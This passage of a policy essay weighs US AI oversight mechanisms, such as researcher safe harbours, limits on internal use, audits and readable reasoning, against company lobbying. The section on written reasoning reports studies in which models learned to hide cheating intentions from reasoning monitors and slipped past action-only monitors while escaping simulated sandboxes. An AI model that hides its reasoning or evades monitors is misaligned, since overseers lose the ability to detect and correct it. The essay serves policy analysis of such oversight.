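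The June draft of the Great American AI Act could also have ruled out state limits. It would have blocked state laws about model development for three years, and it defined development as what a developer does before deployment, including training a model and deciding whether it is safe enough to deploy. Bullock (2026) quotes this definition in *Congress Should Do Something* and warns that courts might read the clause broadly. State rules on models that never leave the company would probably have been among the first blocked. The later FRONTIER Act would preempt state law more narrowly and have outside verifiers consider internal use.

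Whistleblower protection is especially valuable because employees are often the only people who can see how a company uses an unreleased model. Bullock points out that the June draft protected only employees who reported a violation of federal law. An engineer who reported a dangerous but legal experiment would have had no protection. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect employees who report substantial and specific dangers to public safety, even when nobody has broken the law. The office of Lori Trahan, one of the draft's sponsors, signalled it might fix the problem.

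The most ambitious limits on internal use fail the first condition. A rule that stopped a model once it could escape control, or speed up AI research by a certain amount, would need a reliable way to measure those abilities, and Khan notes that neither has an agreed method. A waiting period needs less measurement, and Anthropic has adopted a 14-day one for itself. But it would slow every developer's research and give none an advantage, so the compliance-gap model predicts that few would sponsor it. Capability limits are therefore absent because the techniques are missing, but commercial interest more plausibly explains the lack of required waiting periods. The evidence for the commercial explanation is thin, because no bill that companies weakened has contained a waiting period.

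### Protection for outside researchers

Researchers who want to find out whether a model will help someone make a weapon often have to ask it to do so. This can look exactly like misuse, and it may violate the company's terms of service. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, found that terms of service and account bans discouraged good-faith safety research. They proposed that companies promise not to sue researchers who follow reasonable rules, and refrain from suspending their accounts for the research. They considered company programmes that offer researchers free access an inadequate substitute, partly because the company chooses who takes part.

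Companies can fix most of the problem by changing their terms, but a change to copyright law would not solve it. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption for this kind of research, after concluding that the difficulties came from companies' control of their own platforms and not from the copyright rule.

Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice agree not to retaliate against independent evaluators for testing their models or publishing the results. In return, evaluators must avoid harming users or disrupting the service, and must follow the company's procedure for reporting flaws. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI are among the signatories, so they have already accepted this commitment for models on the European market. No US law requires the same, and SB 53's whistleblower protections don't cover outside testers.

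The first condition clearly holds, since the protection is cheap and companies already promise a version of it in Europe. But companies mostly ignored the idea of a legal safe harbour in the United States rather than fighting it. There is no record of a leading developer campaigning against one, and there is no prominent bill for a developer to weaken. The risk of misuse partly excuses companies, because criminals could claim to be researchers, but a company could register researchers in advance, as the Code in effect allows. Lack of demand is probably the better explanation, since the people who would benefit are a few hundred academics and independent testers with no lobbyists. Developers have little reason to offer the protection unprompted, because outside researchers mostly produce bad news about the product.

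### Written reasoning that monitors can read

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, so a second model can read it and warn people if the first is planning to cheat or deceive them. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) showed in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* that monitoring a model's reasoning caught cheating far better than monitoring its actions alone. But when they penalised the model in training for reasoning that revealed cheating, it eventually learned to hide its intentions and kept cheating. They suggested that developers might have to leave the reasoning alone during training, even if this made the model somewhat worse.

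Monitoring models by reading their reasoning is becoming less reliable. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked. The institute also told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, and recent models more often slipped past a monitor that could see only their actions. This makes readable reasoning more valuable just as it becomes harder to get. The institute says other methods cannot yet fully replace reading models' reasoning.

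A regulator might respond by requiring developers to keep reasoning readable, but developers have no reliable way to comply. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, November 2026) found that models' ability to reason without writing anything down closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the first stage of training. If so, a developer could follow Baker and colleagues' advice fully and still produce models whose reasoning is harder to see. The only reliable way to avoid this would be to limit how capable its models become, which is a much larger step than a transparency rule.

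Developers also have a commercial reason not to preserve long reasoning. Suppose a model writes 10,000 tokens (words or word fragments) of reasoning for each question, at $10 per million tokens, or 10 cents per answer. If its successor needs only 1,000, the cost falls to 1 cent, and the developer saves $90 million on a billion questions. A developer that kept the longer reasoning for monitoring would have higher costs than its rivals. Companies also hide some of the reasoning from customers, partly so that competitors can't copy it, but a government tester could still read it confidentially.

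None of this shows that commercial interests prevented a rule requiring readable reasoning. None of the three state laws on frontier developers includes one, but no company appears to have opposed such a requirement or had it removed. OpenAI also published much of the evidence that the problem is getting worse. A more modest rule is already practical and would require developers to measure how well a monitor can detect bad behaviour from each new model's reasoning, then publish the result alongside the model's other test scores. A developer whose score fell sharply would have to explain why. This rule has no sponsor, but if lawmakers propose it and companies object, that could be evidence of commercial resistance.

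### The mechanisms compared

| Mechanism | Readiness | Who pays | Main sponsors | Status in the US | Likeliest reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks | Ready | Developers, little | Anthropic, OpenAI | Law in three states | Leading developers already had them |
| Incident reports | Ready, though definitions vary | Developers, little | Anthropic, OpenAI | Law in three states | Cheap for companies |
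| Compliance audits | Ready, but few auditors | Large developers | OpenAI, auditing groups | Law in Illinois, with audits from 2028 | Industry opposition and few auditors elsewhere |
| Outside judgement of safety | Early | The largest developers | Anthropic, auditing groups | Voluntary; in the FRONTIER Act | No agreed measure of acceptable risk |
| Compulsory tests before release | Partly ready | Developers, through delay; taxpayers | OpenAI | Voluntary | Limited government capacity and political resistance |
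| Power to block releases | Depends on better tests | Every covered developer | Anthropic | No general power | Cost to nearly every vendor; White House resistance |
| Chip location checks | Ready, with limits | Chip makers and their customers | Lawmakers of both parties, safety groups | Cleared to join the defence bill | Chip industry opposition caused delay |
| Limits on internal use | Waiting periods ready; capability limits not | Every covered developer | Anthropic | None | Missing measures; few willing sponsors |
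| Protected researcher access | Ready | Developers, little | Academics | None; exists in the EU Code | No influential sponsor |
| Readable reasoning | Testing ready; no way to guarantee it | Developers, through higher running costs | Nobody in legislation | None | Missing technique |

Companies' willingness to pay explains the top of the table better than the bottom. The mechanisms that became law first were those that cost leading developers little and that they already practised. Protected access for researchers is the exception, because it is cheap but still missing. This suggests that having an influential sponsor matters, as well as how little companies would have to change to comply.

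### Evidence against the commercial explanation

Mechanisms that companies defeat in one place sometimes succeed in another. Illinois enacted compulsory audits less than a year after California's legislators dropped them, so the industry's success in California delayed audits of the largest developers but did not end the effort to require them. Chip location checks have followed a similar course. Congress could still override the Illinois law before the first audits, but company power alone does not easily explain why Illinois passed it.

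Some companies also ask for rules that would cost them money. Anthropic's request for a power to block releases is the clearest example, and OpenAI wants yearly audits that most states don't currently require. These requests don't settle the companies' motives, but they do mean that a mechanism can have a company's support and still fail because other companies, the White House or Congress won't accept it.

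A bigger problem for the commercial explanation is that there are no agreed ways to measure loss of control or AI-driven AI research. Even without lobbying, a law couldn't require a developer to stay below a limit that nobody can measure. The lack of measures also makes it hard for the strictest of Anthropic's proposals to work, whatever Anthropic wants.

Still, commercial interest may partly explain why the measures are missing. Khan notes that the government lacks the access to models, the methods and the staff needed to develop them, and most of those are inside the companies. A company will usually spend more on making its models capable than on measuring risks that could lead to restrictions on them. OpenAI's plan for CAISI to develop the measures with developers would be quicker than having the government start from nothing, but it would give companies a say over what counts as too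 dangerous. So when a company argues that a rule must wait for better measurement, it matters who is funding that measurement.

### Remedies

Public evaluators would make the government less dependent on companies for knowledge. According to Bullock, the June draft of the Great American AI Act would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI and made it a regulator that could write rules. If CAISI spent all of that on the five or so frontier companies, it could spend about $20 million a year on each. Khan thinks a government evaluator might be faster and more independent than a new private industry because there are so few companies to assess. The UK AI Security Institute's findings on readable reasoning show that a public body can produce evidence that applies to several companies' models.

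Public bodies also face pressure. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that help fund the Food and Drug Administration's reviews, and the agency has worked to deadlines in return. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that drugs the agency approved in the two months before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. Agency staff disputed some of the data. The finding suggests a risk in OpenAI's proposal, which would let a developer release its model if CAISI missed the deadline. Bullock also notes that the commerce secretary, who would have overseen CAISI under the draft, had signalled scepticism about AI safety concerns. Congress can't easily make an administration use the money and powers it gives an evaluator.

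The evidence for independent funding is stronger. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Plants normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and these auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For about half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. The plants then cut their pollution, which suggests they had been relying on lenient audits.

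In Illinois, the audited company will pay its auditor, as under Gujarat's usual system. The Gujarat experiment suggests that assigning auditors randomly and paying them from a pooled fund would help, but the results won't carry over completely to AI. The experiment changed several things at once, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. More importantly, a second inspector could check a smokestack with an instrument that gives a definite answer. A second auditor could similarly verify a finding that a developer ran the tests it promised, but not a judgement about whether a model might escape control, because two honest experts may disagree and nobody can measure who is right. Independent funding should therefore help most with compliance audits and tests of specific abilities, and less with broad judgements of safety.

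Federal lobbying reports list what companies spend but not whether they support a bill. Iowa and Colorado already make lobbyists declare a position on the bills they work on. A federal rule could do the same, and could also require companies to file any text they propose to lawmakers, directly or through a trade association, and to say where they disagree with the association. Without such a rule, in Foster's story about chip tracking, the public could read the association's doubts in March but learned of Nvidia's reported private view only in November, when a lawmaker chose to describe it.

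Companies could get around such a rule by declaring that they were only "monitoring" a bill, or by making their requests in conversation. Disclosure also wouldn't stop anyone from weakening a bill. It would mainly let outsiders check the second and third conditions of the test, which they often can't do now without leaks or staff notes. Similar openness would help after a law passes. Khan warns that an agency free to update its own standards is always open to influence from the most technically capable company involved. She would have the agency use the ordinary process of public notice, comment and written reasons, which would slow urgent changes but leave a record of who asked for them.
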